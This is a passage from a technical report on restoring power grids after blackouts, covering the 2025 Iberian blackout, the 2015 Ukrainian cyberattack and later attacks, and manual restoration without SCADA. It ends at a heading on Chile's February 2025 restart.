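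FERC's review found that every company that had gone beyond the minimum test learned something useful from it, but FERC decided against making such tests compulsory. Crews may have to cut off customers to free the cranking path, and owners of the next power station fear damage for which nobody would pay them. Pollution limits can also restrict testing; one company could run its gas units for only about two hours per test each year. FERC worried that a stricter rule would persuade some owners to stop offering black-start units at all. That is a legitimate concern, but without compulsory tests many grids rely on simulations for the part of the restart that failed in South Australia.

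Tests also take place under favourable conditions. Companies choose the date, bring in extra staff for the longer tests, and have working telephones. They test most units that can burn two fuels on the main fuel, and only a few companies told NERC that they had tried starting on the other.

Testing units one at a time can also make the backup look stronger than it is. Suppose a plan has two black-start units, each with a 90% chance of starting, and needs only one. If their failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one starts is 99%. If both depend on the same gas pipeline, and its failure is the only thing that stops them, that chance is only 90%. Both units could pass every test run while the pipeline was working.

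## The Iberian blackout of April 2025

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, the mainland grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed completely, and both countries had to restart them. Digital Substation puts the lost demand at 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal. More than 50 million people lost power, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 hours in parts of Spain.

ENTSO-E set up a panel of experts from grid operators and regulators across Europe to investigate the blackout. ENTSO-E's *28 April blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2025) announced the panel's factual report in October 2025, and the final report followed in March 2026. The panel found no single cause. It called the event the first European blackout in which excessive voltage drove the collapse.

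### Oscillations and rising voltage

According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the final report, the trouble began with two oscillations. From 12:03 to 12:08, power and voltage in Spain and Portugal oscillated 0.63 times a second, which the panel traced to unstable power electronics in one area of southern Spain. From 12:19 to 12:22, distant parts of the European grid swung against each other more slowly, with one cycle every five seconds.

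Such swings can grow until they split a grid, so the Spanish and French operators acted to damp them. They cut exports from Spain, reconnected lines inside Spain, and set the direct-current cable between the two countries to send a constant 1,000 MW to France.

The measures damped the oscillations but raised the voltage, because Spain now had more lines carrying less power. Spain had little margin for this rise. Its rules allowed up to 435 kilovolts on the 400-kilovolt grid, compared with 420 in most of Europe, but power stations had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. The voltage could therefore be within the operator's limit when generators were about to disconnect.

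Most Spanish wind and solar plants could not help to hold the voltage down. They ran at a fixed power factor, which means that they absorbed reactive power $Q$ in proportion to the real power $P$ they produced, whatever the voltage. At the edge of the permitted range, a power factor of 0.98, the relation is

$$Q = P\tan(\arccos 0.98) \approx 0.20\,P$$

From 12:32:00, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. At that power factor, they would have absorbed about 100 MVAR less reactive power. An empty 70-mile line produces slightly more than that at PJM's highest voltages. Small rooftop solar systems also began to shut down as the voltage rose.

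### The cascade

The times below come from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (a set of briefing slides from 2026) and the Spanish government's inquiry, which the prime minister's office (La Moncloa) published in June 2025.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 MW of wind and solar generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar generation disconnects in Badajoz |
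| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW of wind and solar generation begins to disconnect in five provinces |
| 12:33:18 | Voltage at one point reaches 443.8 kilovolts, more than any plant has to tolerate |
| 12:33:19 | Iberian generators fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:20 | Load shedding begins |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France open |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current cable to France stops as the voltage collapses |

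Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power and left its lines more lightly loaded. Both effects raised the voltage at other plants, which then disconnected too. Spain lost more than 2.5 GW of generation in about 78 seconds, including the smaller losses before the Granada failure.

Some plants probably disconnected too early. The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, measured 418 kilovolts, well within the limits, just before a transformer near Granada disconnected. The owner's relay measured a voltage on the transformer's other side that would normally correspond to about 440 kilovolts. The Spanish government's committee could not establish the transformer's exact disconnection setting, but other recordings from the site showed no voltage more than 8% above normal. The relay also seems to have acted without the delay that newer plants need to ride out a brief surge.

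Spain's voltage was more than 10% above normal for 16 seconds, according to a passage of the final report reproduced in gruizlegal's *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026). Under Europe's scale for classifying grid incidents, an overvoltage counts only if it lasts more than 30 seconds, so this one did not qualify, although it was dangerous.

### Why load shedding could not stop it

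Load shedding, which disconnects demand as the frequency falls, worked as designed. Relays first disconnected 2,037 MW of pumps at hydroelectric storage stations. They then disconnected customers in six steps between 49 and 48 Hz. The frequency fell through all six in 1.44 seconds.

By the time the frequency fell to 49 Hz, the voltage had spent more than two seconds above the limit that plants must tolerate, and Iberia had been out of step with France for one second. Losing step reversed the flow of power between them, taking Spain from importing 3,807 MW to exporting 5,587 MW in 0.9 seconds and making the shortage much worse. The direct-current cable also kept sending about 1,000 MW to France because of the setting operators had chosen to damp the oscillations.

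Disconnecting more customers would not have solved the problem, because the shortage of power resulted from the high voltage. La Moncloa's committee concluded that load shedding had probably worsened the overvoltage by further reducing the load on the lines. At 12:33:23, after the last step of load shedding, some voltages were still more than 20% above normal and generators were still disconnecting.

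The Balearic Islands lost 96.5 MW when their cable from the mainland stopped, and the frequency of their grid fell to 49.009 Hz. Local generators made up the shortage, and no customers lost power.

Greater inertia would not have prevented the mainland blackout either. In the panel's simulations, Iberia lost synchronism even with more inertia, and UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), by British energy researchers, also rejects a lack of inertia as the cause. Spain's inertia averaged 2.3 seconds, above the 2 seconds that ENTSO-E recommends. Rouco, Lobato and Echavarren, at Comillas university in Madrid, calculated only 1.3 seconds for the south. They used inertia to map where the large spinning generators were, because these can also control voltage. Their figure therefore suggests that the area where the cascade began was short of voltage control.

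### Reactors that operators switched by hand

Red Eléctrica's main equipment for lowering voltage was its shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power when connected to the grid. At 12:32 only about 58% of their capacity was connected. Operators had disconnected some reactors minutes earlier, when the oscillations pulled the voltage down, and now needed to reconnect them.

The operators had to choose which reactors to connect and then order the switching. They could not finish in time, because the Granada transformer disconnected 57 seconds after the voltage began its final rise, and within another 21 seconds the cascade had passed the point beyond which plants could not be expected to stay connected. After the 12:03 oscillation, the operators had also called for another power station in the south, the one that could start soonest, but it was not ready by 12:33.

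The panel recommends automatic control of the reactors. Its simulations support this by showing that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Because each reactor is either fully on or fully off, the controller would need careful settings to avoid switching reactors every few seconds in response to a slow oscillation. This machine-speed control would need only fairly simple automation, not AI.

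### The dispute over responsibility

Red Eléctrica and the companies that own the power stations blame each other. In its response to the final report, headed "Red Eléctrica no falló" (Red Eléctrica did not fail), Red Eléctrica (2026) blamed generators for disconnecting wrongly and for controlling voltage less than the rules required. Aelec, the large electricity companies' association, argued before a parliamentary commission in June 2026 that Red Eléctrica had run the grid on the day of the blackout with the year's lowest level of synchronous generation (power from large spinning machines) and had ignored earlier warnings about voltage (Bolsamania, *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón*, 2026).

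Evidence supports both complaints. Eleven thermal units (nuclear, coal and gas) were running at 12:30, fewer than on any other day of 2025 up to the inquiry. Red Eléctrica had planned for twelve, but after one broke down the evening before, it scheduled a replacement only until 9 a.m. It told La Moncloa's committee that voltages had been normal and that it expected to be able to control them without the extra unit.

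The committee found from the generators' own data that several of the units that were running absorbed less reactive power than Red Eléctrica expected, and that some produced it. At one unit in the south, the amount absorbed was unrelated to the voltage. Red Eléctrica also checked 850 renewable and similar plants and reported that almost 22% were outside their permitted power factor.

These failings made each other worse. With so few units running, Red Eléctrica depended more on each of them to control voltage, yet the panel found that Spanish rules set no clear standard for how quickly a generator should respond and no financial penalty for falling short.

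The panel left it to national authorities to assign liability. In April 2026 the CNMC, Spain's competition and energy regulator, opened proceedings against Red Eléctrica and 19 proceedings against power plants, according to Ara's *Competition points to Red Eléctrica for its role during the blackout* (2026). More cases followed. Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026) reports that the regulator expects to close about fifty cases in March 2027, leaving Red Eléctrica's until last.

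The first proposed fines, in December 2026, are for minor infringements and cannot exceed €600,000, according to Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026). El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) counts only three cases that the regulator, the CNMC, classed as very serious, including those against Red Eléctrica's parent company, Redeia, and the utility Iberdrola. The fines will not settle who caused the blackout. CNMC (2026) says opening a case does not attribute the cause to the company concerned, and some cases concern conduct on other days.

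### Restarting Spain and Portugal

Red Eléctrica had plans to restore seven zones of mainland Spain using black-start hydroelectric stations. It could also draw power from the live grids to the north and south. Power arrived from France 11 minutes after the collapse.

| Time | Progress |
|---|---|
| 12:44 | Power arrives from France in the Basque Country |
| 13:04 | Power arrives from Morocco; the connection later fails and resumes at 14:34 |
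| 13:07 | The first Spanish customers, using 31 MW, get power back in Irun |
| 14:46 | All nuclear stations have outside power for their own equipment |
| 15:14 | The first thermal unit connects |
| 18:36 | Portugal receives power through Spain |
| 19:53 | Operators join the Catalan and Basque islands |
| 00:22 | Portugal's grid is fully back in service |
| About 04:00 | Spain's transmission grid is fully back in service |
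| 07:00 | 99.95% of Spanish demand has power |

Restarting from within was much less reliable. Attempts failed in Galicia, eastern Asturias, Cantabria, the Levante (the eastern coast), Toledo and Andalusia, and operators had to bring power into those regions from neighbouring zones. Of the three main Spanish electrical islands, Catalonia and the Basque Country had support from France, and the south had support from Morocco. If France and Morocco had also lost power, the blackout would probably have lasted much longer. This supports PJM's policy of planning for a restart without outside help.

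Portugal relied on two stations to restart its grid, the Tapada do Outeiro gas plant near Porto and the Castelo de Bode hydroelectric plant, according to Enlit. The encyclopedia article *2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* says the first plant's black start succeeded at 16:11, more than three and a half hours after the collapse, and the second's at 17:26. Just over an hour later, Portugal could also draw power from the European grid through Spain.

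Voice communications failed at distribution companies and power stations, although the transmission operators' own systems kept working. Operators in a fully staffed control room could therefore still have trouble reaching the people who had to start a generator or reconnect customers.

Solar plants that operators could neither monitor nor control destabilised the islands. Suppose an island with 200 MW of generation running reconnects a neighbourhood that needs 10 MW, the most that the 5% rule allows. If rooftop panels there start producing 15 MW, the neighbourhood goes from drawing 10 MW to supplying 5 MW. The island's generators must then cut their output by 15 MW. If they cannot do so quickly enough, the frequency rises and relays may shut the island down. The blackout began near midday in sunny weather, when this risk was high.

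Even with these setbacks, the restoration was quick for a grid of this size, and it depended heavily on remote control. Red Eléctrica (2026) reports more than 7,000 remote switching operations. That averages seven or eight a minute if all of them took place in the fifteen and a half hours before Spain's transmission grid was fully live. At ten minutes per operation, crews working at the equipment would have needed nearly 1,200 crew-hours, not counting travel.

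### Recommendations and progress by late 2026

The panel made four main recommendations for restoration:

- Power stations should undergo realistic tests of black start and of running in an island at least every three years. The tests should include actual loads, such as hydroelectric pumps or batteries.
- Transmission operators, distribution companies and major grid users should train together at least every three years, including on how to reconnect customers and join islands.
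- Grid operators and important power stations should have at least 24 hours of voice communication and remote readings that do not depend on public telecommunications.
- Operators should have clear rules for when small solar plants may reconnect during a restoration.

The testing interval matches NERC's, but NERC's minimum test does not require a real load. Twenty-four hours of communications would have covered the 2025 restoration with several hours to spare, but would be too little for a blackout that damaged equipment or one in which no neighbouring grid had power to share.

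To prevent another collapse, the panel also recommends that Spain keep to the 420-kilovolt limit, that renewable plants respond to voltage, and that defence plans react to fast voltage changes as well as falling frequency. All its recommendations are voluntary, and the panel has no mandate to monitor whether they are followed.

Some changes began before the final report. Red Eléctrica tightened its operating standards straight after the blackout. The US electricity research institute EPRI (2025) reported that Red Eléctrica was due to start using renewable plants' voltage control in the last quarter of 2025.

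Planning for a restart has moved more slowly. In October 2026 the European Commission opened a case against Spain for failing to update its blackout response plan by the January deadline, according to RTVE's *Bruselas abre expediente a España por no actualizar su plan de respuesta* (2026). The same month, a CNMC investigation found outdated plans and failures at power stations, as Qué!'s *La investigación del apagón de la CNMC* (2026) reports. The regulator also reprimanded Red Eléctrica for poor coordination and told it to exercise more control over the stations that restart the grid. The CNMC warned that nobody had ever fully tested the restoration process, according to González's *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (2026).

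## Restoring power by hand after the 2015 attack in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, attackers used the remote control systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies to cause a blackout, then wrecked parts of those systems to slow the recovery. It was the first publicly acknowledged blackout caused by a cyberattack. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, and most customers had power again within about six hours. Spain's operators, by contrast, restarted their grid in 2025 largely by remote control.

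### How the attackers cut the power

The three companies run regional distribution networks, which take power from the national transmission grid and deliver it to customers at lower voltages. Prykarpattyaoblenergo serves the area around Ivano-Frankivsk in western Ukraine, Chernivtsioblenergo serves the neighbouring Chernivtsi region, and Kyivoblenergo serves the region around the capital. The main public account is E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). E-ISAC, which North American electricity companies use to share information about threats, produced it with specialists from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation.

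The attackers first got into the companies' office computers, probably through emails with infected attachments. Over at least six months they studied the networks and stole passwords that let them log in to the control systems as staff. On the afternoon of 23 December they took over dispatchers' workstations and opened breakers at one substation after another. According to ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), an alert from the US government's industrial cybersecurity team, the dispatchers could watch this on their screens but could not use their keyboards or mice.

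CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, the public version of the US government's account, reports that the three attacks began within 30 minutes of each other and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. In 2021 the US government attributed them to the Russian state.

E-ISAC concluded that the attackers caused the blackout by sending commands through the companies' own control software to open the breakers. Early news coverage had blamed malware found in the companies' computers, but E-ISAC found that the malware only helped the attackers get in and delay the recovery. Because the breakers had opened as designed, they were still in working order, as were the lines and transformers, which made the recovery much easier.

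### How the attackers obstructed the recovery

The attackers also prepared for the companies' response. They changed passwords to keep staff out of important systems, and they erased files that workstations and servers needed to start up. At the substations, they corrupted the devices that translate the control room's commands for the local equipment. Even with a working computer, a dispatcher could not have remotely closed the breakers that depended on these devices. Neither the companies nor the manufacturers could repair the devices, so the companies had to replace them.

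The attackers also targeted backup power and telephones. At one company, half an hour before the first breaker opened, they scheduled the main data centre to lose power several hours later. Another company lost the internal telephone system that connected it to its regional offices and substations. This was potentially the most serious obstacle to manual restoration, because crews in the field need to know which breakers to close and in what order.

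The attackers also flooded at least one call centre with thousands of calls. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) describes a three-hour flood of calls at Kyivoblenergo. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) describes a similar flood at Prykarpattyaoblenergo, which asked its customers to stop calling, so both companies may have been affected. E-ISAC first thought the calls were meant to hide the extent of the blackout from the companies, but later considered it more likely that the attackers wanted to frustrate customers. ICS-CERT found that the calls also disrupted coordination inside the company.

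### How crews restored power

Operators first took SCADA offline because the attackers could otherwise have reopened any breaker the staff closed. This also cut off readings from the substations, so for a time the operators knew much less about the state of their networks.

The companies then sent staff to the substations. SANS's *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* describes how they switched the equipment from automatic to manual mode and closed the breakers there. On older equipment, a switch beside the breaker typically sets whether it is operated from the control room or locally. Once a crew selects local control, nobody can reopen the breaker remotely.

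Before closing a breaker, a crew has to rule out a real fault on the line, since reconnecting a short circuit could damage equipment or injure someone. Protective relays usually leave an indication when they open a breaker. If there is no indication, someone probably opened the breaker by command, and the line is more likely to be safe to reconnect.

The best timing data available are for Kyivoblenergo. From about 3:35 p.m. it lost 30 substations, seven at 110 kilovolts and 23 at 35 kilovolts, and 80,000 customers lost power. All of them had power again by 6:56 p.m., three hours and 21 minutes later.

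Sobczak and Behr report that at 6 p.m., two and a half hours into the outage, one company's control centre lost its backup power, which prevented its systems from restarting. This left dispatchers unable to see the network, but crews could still close breakers at the substations without the control centre's computers.

The speed of this kind of restoration depends on how many places the crews have to visit. If they divide the work evenly, the time is roughly

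$$T = \frac{N\,t}{c}$$

where $N$ is the number of substations, $t$ is the time for each visit, including the drive, and $c$ is the number of crews. Six crews taking 40 minutes per substation would visit 30 substations in 200 minutes, close to Kyivoblenergo's time. (The crew numbers and visit times here are invented.) Two crews would need ten hours. If six crews had to visit 300 substations, they would need more than 33 hours, far longer than most substation batteries last.

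Crews may have fewer substations to visit if they reconnect the 110-kilovolt ones first. A 110-kilovolt substation often supplies several 35-kilovolt ones, so reconnecting it may restore power to smaller substations whose own breakers are still closed.

### Conflicting counts and durations

Accounts differ on how many substations the attack affected. E-ISAC counts at least 27 across the three companies but suspects the true number is higher. *10 Years Since the First Ukraine Power Grid Attack*, by the industrial security company Dragos, gives 30, and Kessler's *Lessons Learned from the Power Outage in Ukraine* gives about 30. ICS-CERT and Idaho National Laboratory both put the number above 50. The higher figure is more plausible because Kyivoblenergo alone reported 30, and the other two companies also lost substations.

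Accounts differ less on the number of customers who lost power. Most give 225,000, while the Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of a power grid in eastern Ukraine* gives more than 230,000 residents. Kessler points out that a customer is a home or other building with a connection, so more than 225,000 people lost power.

SANS reports that the companies restored all services in three to six hours, and Idaho National Laboratory gives six hours. According to Kessler, most customers waited less than six hours and the whole outage lasted less than ten. The figures may differ because some describe a typical customer and others the last one to get power back. Six hours is a reasonable estimate for most customers, but a few may have waited longer.

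### Months without remote control

Restoring the remote controls took far longer than restoring the power. According to CISA's account, first published on 25 February 2016, all three companies were still running under constrained operations 64 days after the attack. Idaho National Laboratory reports that the companies still could not operate the substation breakers remotely after more than two months.

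The distribution companies delayed reconnecting their controls partly because they had to replace damaged equipment and partly because they could not be sure the attackers had gone. E&E News, an energy news service, quotes Michael Assante of SANS asking how a company could know that no other malware was hidden in its systems. The concern was justified, because in January 2016 energy companies in Ukraine received another round of infected emails, which imitated messages from the national grid company. Reconnecting too early might have given the attackers a second chance to open the breakers.

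Even after power is restored, a company running its network by hand is slower to respond to new outages. A dispatcher with SCADA can see a breaker open and often close it again within minutes. Without SCADA, the company may learn of the outage from a customer's call and then has to send someone out. A manual fallback that can restore power in an afternoon therefore also needs enough staff to cover the substations day and night, for months if necessary, until the company trusts its computers again.

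### Why the restoration was quick

E&E News credits the restoration of power to manual controls that dated from Soviet times. The companies had added remote control to equipment that workers could still operate by hand on site. E-ISAC thinks this automation may have attracted the attackers, because it let someone open many breakers remotely.

The delay in restoring remote control shows how much manual operation mattered. If the breakers had worked only by remote control, the companies would have had to rebuild their workstations and replace the corrupted devices before reconnecting many of their customers. They might have found a faster way to reconnect the most important substations, but the outage could easily have lasted days or weeks.

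The staff also knew how to use the manual controls. ICS-CERT found that the companies had no plan for a control system being used against them, but that their experience with manual operation allowed them to recover quickly. Suzanne Spaulding, then a senior official at the US Department of Homeland Security, also credited the people who "got in trucks and knew where to go". Much of this evidence comes from interviews with the companies' own staff, who had reason to present their response well, but they did have plenty of practice. Kessler notes that Ukrainian customers often lost power, especially in winter, and Sobczak and Behr describe years of electricity rationing after independence.

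Idaho National Laboratory lists the main losses as communication devices and computer hard drives. Skilled crews would have achieved much less if the attackers had damaged the heavy equipment, because closing a breaker does not help if the transformer behind it has burned out and a replacement is years away.

The attackers may have chosen to do limited damage. Vlad Styran, who runs a security company in Kyiv, told Sobczak and Behr that the attack looked like a demonstration of power or a field test, and that attackers who wanted to do real harm would have chosen different targets. But these attackers worked hard to prolong the blackout, which suggests that they wanted more than a brief demonstration. They may have underestimated how quickly people could restore power without computers.

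The transmission grid that supplied the three companies also kept running. When a crew closed a breaker, they connected customers to a large grid whose frequency and voltage were already stable. They did not have to perform a black start or join islands, which operators in Spain and Portugal had to do in 2025. The Ukrainian crews' six hours are therefore a poor guide to how long manual restoration would take after a national blackout.

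The area was also small. Marty Edwards, who directed ICS-CERT at the time, told E&E News that a company can keep some manual control more easily when its staff work in one small region than when they are scattered across several US states. Mild weather helped too. Temperatures in parts of Ukraine reached the fifties Fahrenheit (10 to 15°C) that day, while Kyiv's December average is below freezing. Few people were in danger from the cold, and heaters that all came on at once would have drawn less power than on a freezing night.

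All three companies had manual controls, experienced staff and intact equipment, so it is impossible to tell from this attack how much each contributed to the recovery. Restoring power within hours by any method probably required intact equipment and a live transmission grid. The manual controls and crews let the companies restore power without the damaged computers. ICS-CERT and SANS warned that companies more dependent on automation might not recover as well, even from an attack that did no more physical damage. Those warnings led US utilities and lawmakers to reconsider manual controls.

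### Later attacks in Ukraine, Poland and Britain

A second attack cut power in Kyiv in 2016, and another caused an outage in Ukraine in October 2022. The security company Mandiant, which investigated the October 2022 attack, reported that the attackers probably opened substation breakers through the victim's control software while Russian missiles were striking infrastructure across the country. Two days later they wiped office computers. Dragos mentions a different attack from earlier in 2022, which used malware called Industroyer2. Mandiant did not publish how many people lost power in the October attack, for how long, or how the victim restored it, so the attack is not evidence that the manual methods used in 2015 still worked seven years later.

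The other recent attacks did much less to the supply of electricity.

| Attack | What stopped | What kept running | How long the disruption lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Supply to about 225,000 customers | The transmission grid | About six hours for most customers; more than two months for remote control |
| Ukraine, October 2022 | Supply from at least one substation | Not public | Not public |
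| Poland, December 2025: wind and solar farms | Grid operators' contact with at least 30 farms | The farms' generation | No loss of supply |
| Poland, December 2025: smaller heat plant | A steam turbine and water treatment | Heat for 50,000 residents | A short outage at the plant |
| Britain, July 2026 | One small generator | The rest of the grid | Four days |

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, a national computer security team, describes how they damaged controllers in the substations that connect the farms to the grid. The distribution companies could no longer monitor or control the farms, but they kept generating. Local automatic operation preserved the supply, whereas in Ukraine in 2015 people had to restore it. The Polish substations were normally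 unstaffed, so nobody would have been there to take over if generation had stopped.

The attackers' access also created a risk that the farms would stop generating. CERT Polska reports that losing all 30 would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time. But in a blackout, generators that operators cannot control are a hazard, as Spain's solar plants were in 2025. In two cases the attackers also disabled protective relays. A farm can keep generating without one, but a short circuit could then do far more damage unless a backup relay opens a breaker.

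The attackers also tried to erase the computers of a large plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers, but security software detected and blocked the attempt. According to *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland* (Paganini, 2026), neither electricity generation nor heat supply stopped. Because the software blocked the attack, it did not test whether the plant's staff could have managed without the computers.

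CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed that a smaller heat plant did have to recover from another attack that month, which shut down its steam turbine and water treatment equipment. The plant stopped producing electricity and heat together, but its operators responded quickly enough to keep customers' heating on. Of the later attacks, this is the closest to the Ukrainian restoration, because people at the site limited the harm. They may also have had more time than a grid operator would, because a heating network stores warmth in its water and in the buildings it serves, which can keep customers warm during a short interruption at the plant.

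In Britain, staff took much longer to bring a small generator back into service after an attack in July 2026. Stan (2026), in *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days*, attributes the story to the Telegraph, which blamed hackers linked to Iran. The government said the wider energy system was never at risk, according to TechRadar's *How did Iran manage to knock a UK power generator offline*. The grid's spare capacity protected customers while the generator was down, because other power stations could easily replace its small output.

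The reason for the four-day delay is not public. In a TechRadar interview, security adviser Muhammad Yahya Patel asked whether small operators are prepared to contain and recover from such attacks. One possible explanation is that a generator is much harder to run by hand than a substation. A person can open or close a breaker by hand, but a gas turbine, for example, needs continuous control of its fuel, speed and temperature. Its owner would be unwise to start it if the software that prevents it from overspeeding might be corrupt. The owner may also have chosen to keep the generator off during the investigation, since nobody urgently needed its power. After a national blackout, however, a four-day delay at a black-start unit could delay the restart of everything that depends on it.

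## Planning a restoration without control-room computers

In Ukraine in 2015, crews closed breakers by hand to reconnect customers to a transmission grid that was still running. If that grid had also shut down, operators would have had to perform a black start without SCADA. In 2017 FERC and NERC published a study of this situation, *Planning Restoration Absent SCADA or EMS*. (An EMS, or energy management system, is the software that analyses the readings SCADA collects.) All eight participating companies said they could still carry out their restoration plans, but more slowly and with more people.

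### What the eight companies reported

In January 2016, after reviewing nine companies' restoration plans, FERC recommended a closer look at the steps that would be difficult without SCADA. The study team then recruited eight volunteers, read their plans and procedures, and visited each of them. It asked how they would cope with five kinds of failure:

- Some substations stop sending readings.
- Substations across the grid stop sending readings, for example because a late start has let their batteries run down.
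- The whole SCADA system or EMS fails.
- The data link between control centres fails.
- A generator needed for the restart loses its control system.

The answers describe what the companies expected to be able to do, and nobody tested them by shutting down a grid. Most of the companies had never included a loss of SCADA in a restoration exercise. The few that had done so wanted security escorts for crews, more training for people in unfamiliar roles and better forms for recording meter readings. The companies were probably better prepared than average, since the team had looked for competent ones with experience of blackouts, hurricanes or severe winters.

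Their claim is most plausible for the early steps, because much of a black start already happens at the equipment. Black-start units can start without SCADA, and specialists join islands from the substation whether or not SCADA is working. At one company, station staff would start their units without orders if the control room could not reach them, then wait for permission to connect.

### Crews in place of remote control

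Without remote control, a company has to decide which substations to visit first. Some companies in the FERC study had chosen these in advance, picking those that connect large power stations, several of the highest-voltage lines or a neighbouring grid. One had sorted its substations into three groups: bases with skilled staff around the clock, substations that crews from each base would inspect on set routes, and substations that crews would visit only if they had a reason to.

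The companies disagreed about whether to assign people by name. Assigning specific people to specific substations in advance saves time, but holidays and illness soon make the assignments out of date. Some companies preferred to have several people in each district who could work at any of its substations. Most also expected traffic to delay their crews, and one had arranged for helicopters.

After a crew has switched the breakers at a substation, someone may have to stay to read the meters. Some companies would give this job to line maintenance or construction workers so that the skilled switching crew could move to the next site. Shifts would last 12 hours, or 16 at most. Substations often have a cot or two but seldom enough food, water or toilets for a long stay, and nearby hotels may have no power either.

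A separate assessment by the North American Transmission Forum, an association of grid companies, was less optimistic about how long manual operation could continue. *Bulk Electric Systems Operations absent Energy Management System* (2017) considers a complete loss of SCADA across several regions for several days. It concludes that companies could not operate manually indefinitely, partly because this would need the same people who were repairing the grid.

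### Readings by radio and satellite phone

The control room would also depend on these crews to know the state of the grid. They would read voltages from the substation's panels and report them by landline, company radio or satellite phone. All eight companies worried that the public mobile network would be overloaded. Some had doubts about satellite phones too, because many users would compete for capacity and the delay makes conversation harder.

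SCADA normally updates within seconds, but collecting readings by voice is slow. If each call takes two minutes, one person needs two hours to hear from 60 substations, and by then the first reading is two hours old. Five people could do it in 24 minutes, so companies planned to bring extra staff into the control room. One company had a "communicator" to organise the incoming figures, and others had "pinners" to mark the state of each line and breaker on a paper diagram.

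Even a correct reading may need converting. Substation meters generally show current in amperes, while control rooms work in megawatts, so operators keep tables based on

$$S = \sqrt{3}\,V I$$

where $V$ is the line's voltage, $I$ is the current and $S$ is the total power, including reactive power. A line at 138 kilovolts carrying 500 amperes has an $S$ of about 120 megavolt-amperes, or close to 120 MW if little of it is reactive. An operator who used the table for the wrong voltage could badly misjudge how heavily the line was loaded.

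NATF surveyed companies about what they would need most without SCADA. The companies ranked voice contact with other organisations first, voice contact with their own staff second, and sending people to substations seventh of eleven.

### Controlling each island

Frequency is easier to manage without SCADA than voltage because the station whose generator holds frequency steady can measure it directly. The station's staff report the reading to the control room by phone. If that generator's digital controls fail, the companies would use another generator to hold frequency steady. If the generator is lost altogether, they would rely on a different island. These fallbacks work if the failure is confined to one station.

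Reconnecting customers takes more coordination. The control room has to agree each step with the crew at the substation and the staff at the power station, then wait for both to confirm that voltage and frequency are stable. Most of the companies used a spreadsheet to track each island's generation, load and reserve. Some also used it to predict how far connecting the next block of customers would lower the frequency.

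Operators would also lose two programs they normally use to judge whether the grid is secure. A state estimator combines SCADA readings into a consistent picture of the grid, and contingency analysis calculates what would happen if a line or generator failed. Neither is much use early in a black start, because both analyse a network that is already live. Engineers can instead work from simulations made in advance, and rerun them with readings from the field if crews have to depart from the plan.

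Manual analysis becomes much harder as the islands grow and join, because there are more possible failures to check and the readings may be out of date before an engineer has typed them in. One company planned a model that staff could update every several hours. That might be often enough to choose the next line to energise on a quiet grid, but operators could not use it to follow a disturbance. FERC found that manual analysis might become less feasible at this stage, so the companies have less reason to be confident about finishing a restoration than about starting one.

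The companies might therefore stop before the last step and keep the islands apart. They would also keep them apart if they suspected a cyberattack and had not established that the danger was over, since a second attack on a joined grid could black out everything again. But separate islands are more fragile. Suppose two islands each have 500 MW running and a 50 MW generator fails. The island with that generator loses 10% of its generation, whereas a joined grid would lose 5%. Separation also gives little protection if the attacker can reach the controls in both islands.

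### Whether the crews can outrun the batteries

The number of crews matters most when it decides whether they finish before the substation batteries run down. Suppose a restoration plan includes 60 substations, each visit takes 65 minutes including travel, and the batteries last the usual eight hours. (The first two figures are invented.) If each crew visits one substation per round, the previous section's formula for the total time becomes

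$$T = \left\lceil \frac{N}{c} \right\rceil t$$

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number of rounds.

| Crews | Rounds | Time to finish | Unfinished after 8 hours | Time to finish if crews leave an hour late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3 | 3 h 15 min | None | 4 h 15 min |
| 9 | 7 | 7 h 35 min | None | 8 h 35 min |
| 8 | 8 | 8 h 40 min | 4 substations | 9 h 40 min |

With eight crews, the batteries fail during the last round. At the four unfinished substations, the crews may need a portable generator before they can safely energise anything. If one of those substations is on the cranking path, it could delay the restart of the power stations beyond it.

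A ninth crew would get the work done with 25 minutes to spare, but a one-hour delay would leave six substations unfinished when the batteries failed. The company with 25 crews could wait more than four hours and still finish in time.

Early visits also make the batteries last longer, because crews can switch off equipment that the substation does not need. If a crew halves the drain 3 hours 15 minutes into the blackout, the remaining charge lasts about 9.5 hours instead of 4.75. The battery then runs out nearly 13 hours after the blackout began.

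The calculation leaves out the people who stay behind to read meters. If 20 of the 60 substations need someone at all times, staffing them in 12-hour shifts requires another 40 people a day. A company could therefore have enough crews to switch every substation once but too few people to monitor the restored grid.

Some companies avoid the race by installing generators at every substation on their restoration paths. The generators need fuel deliveries in a long blackout, and one company pointed out that the delivery trucks might be parked behind garage doors that open only with electricity.

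### Chile's restart in February 2025

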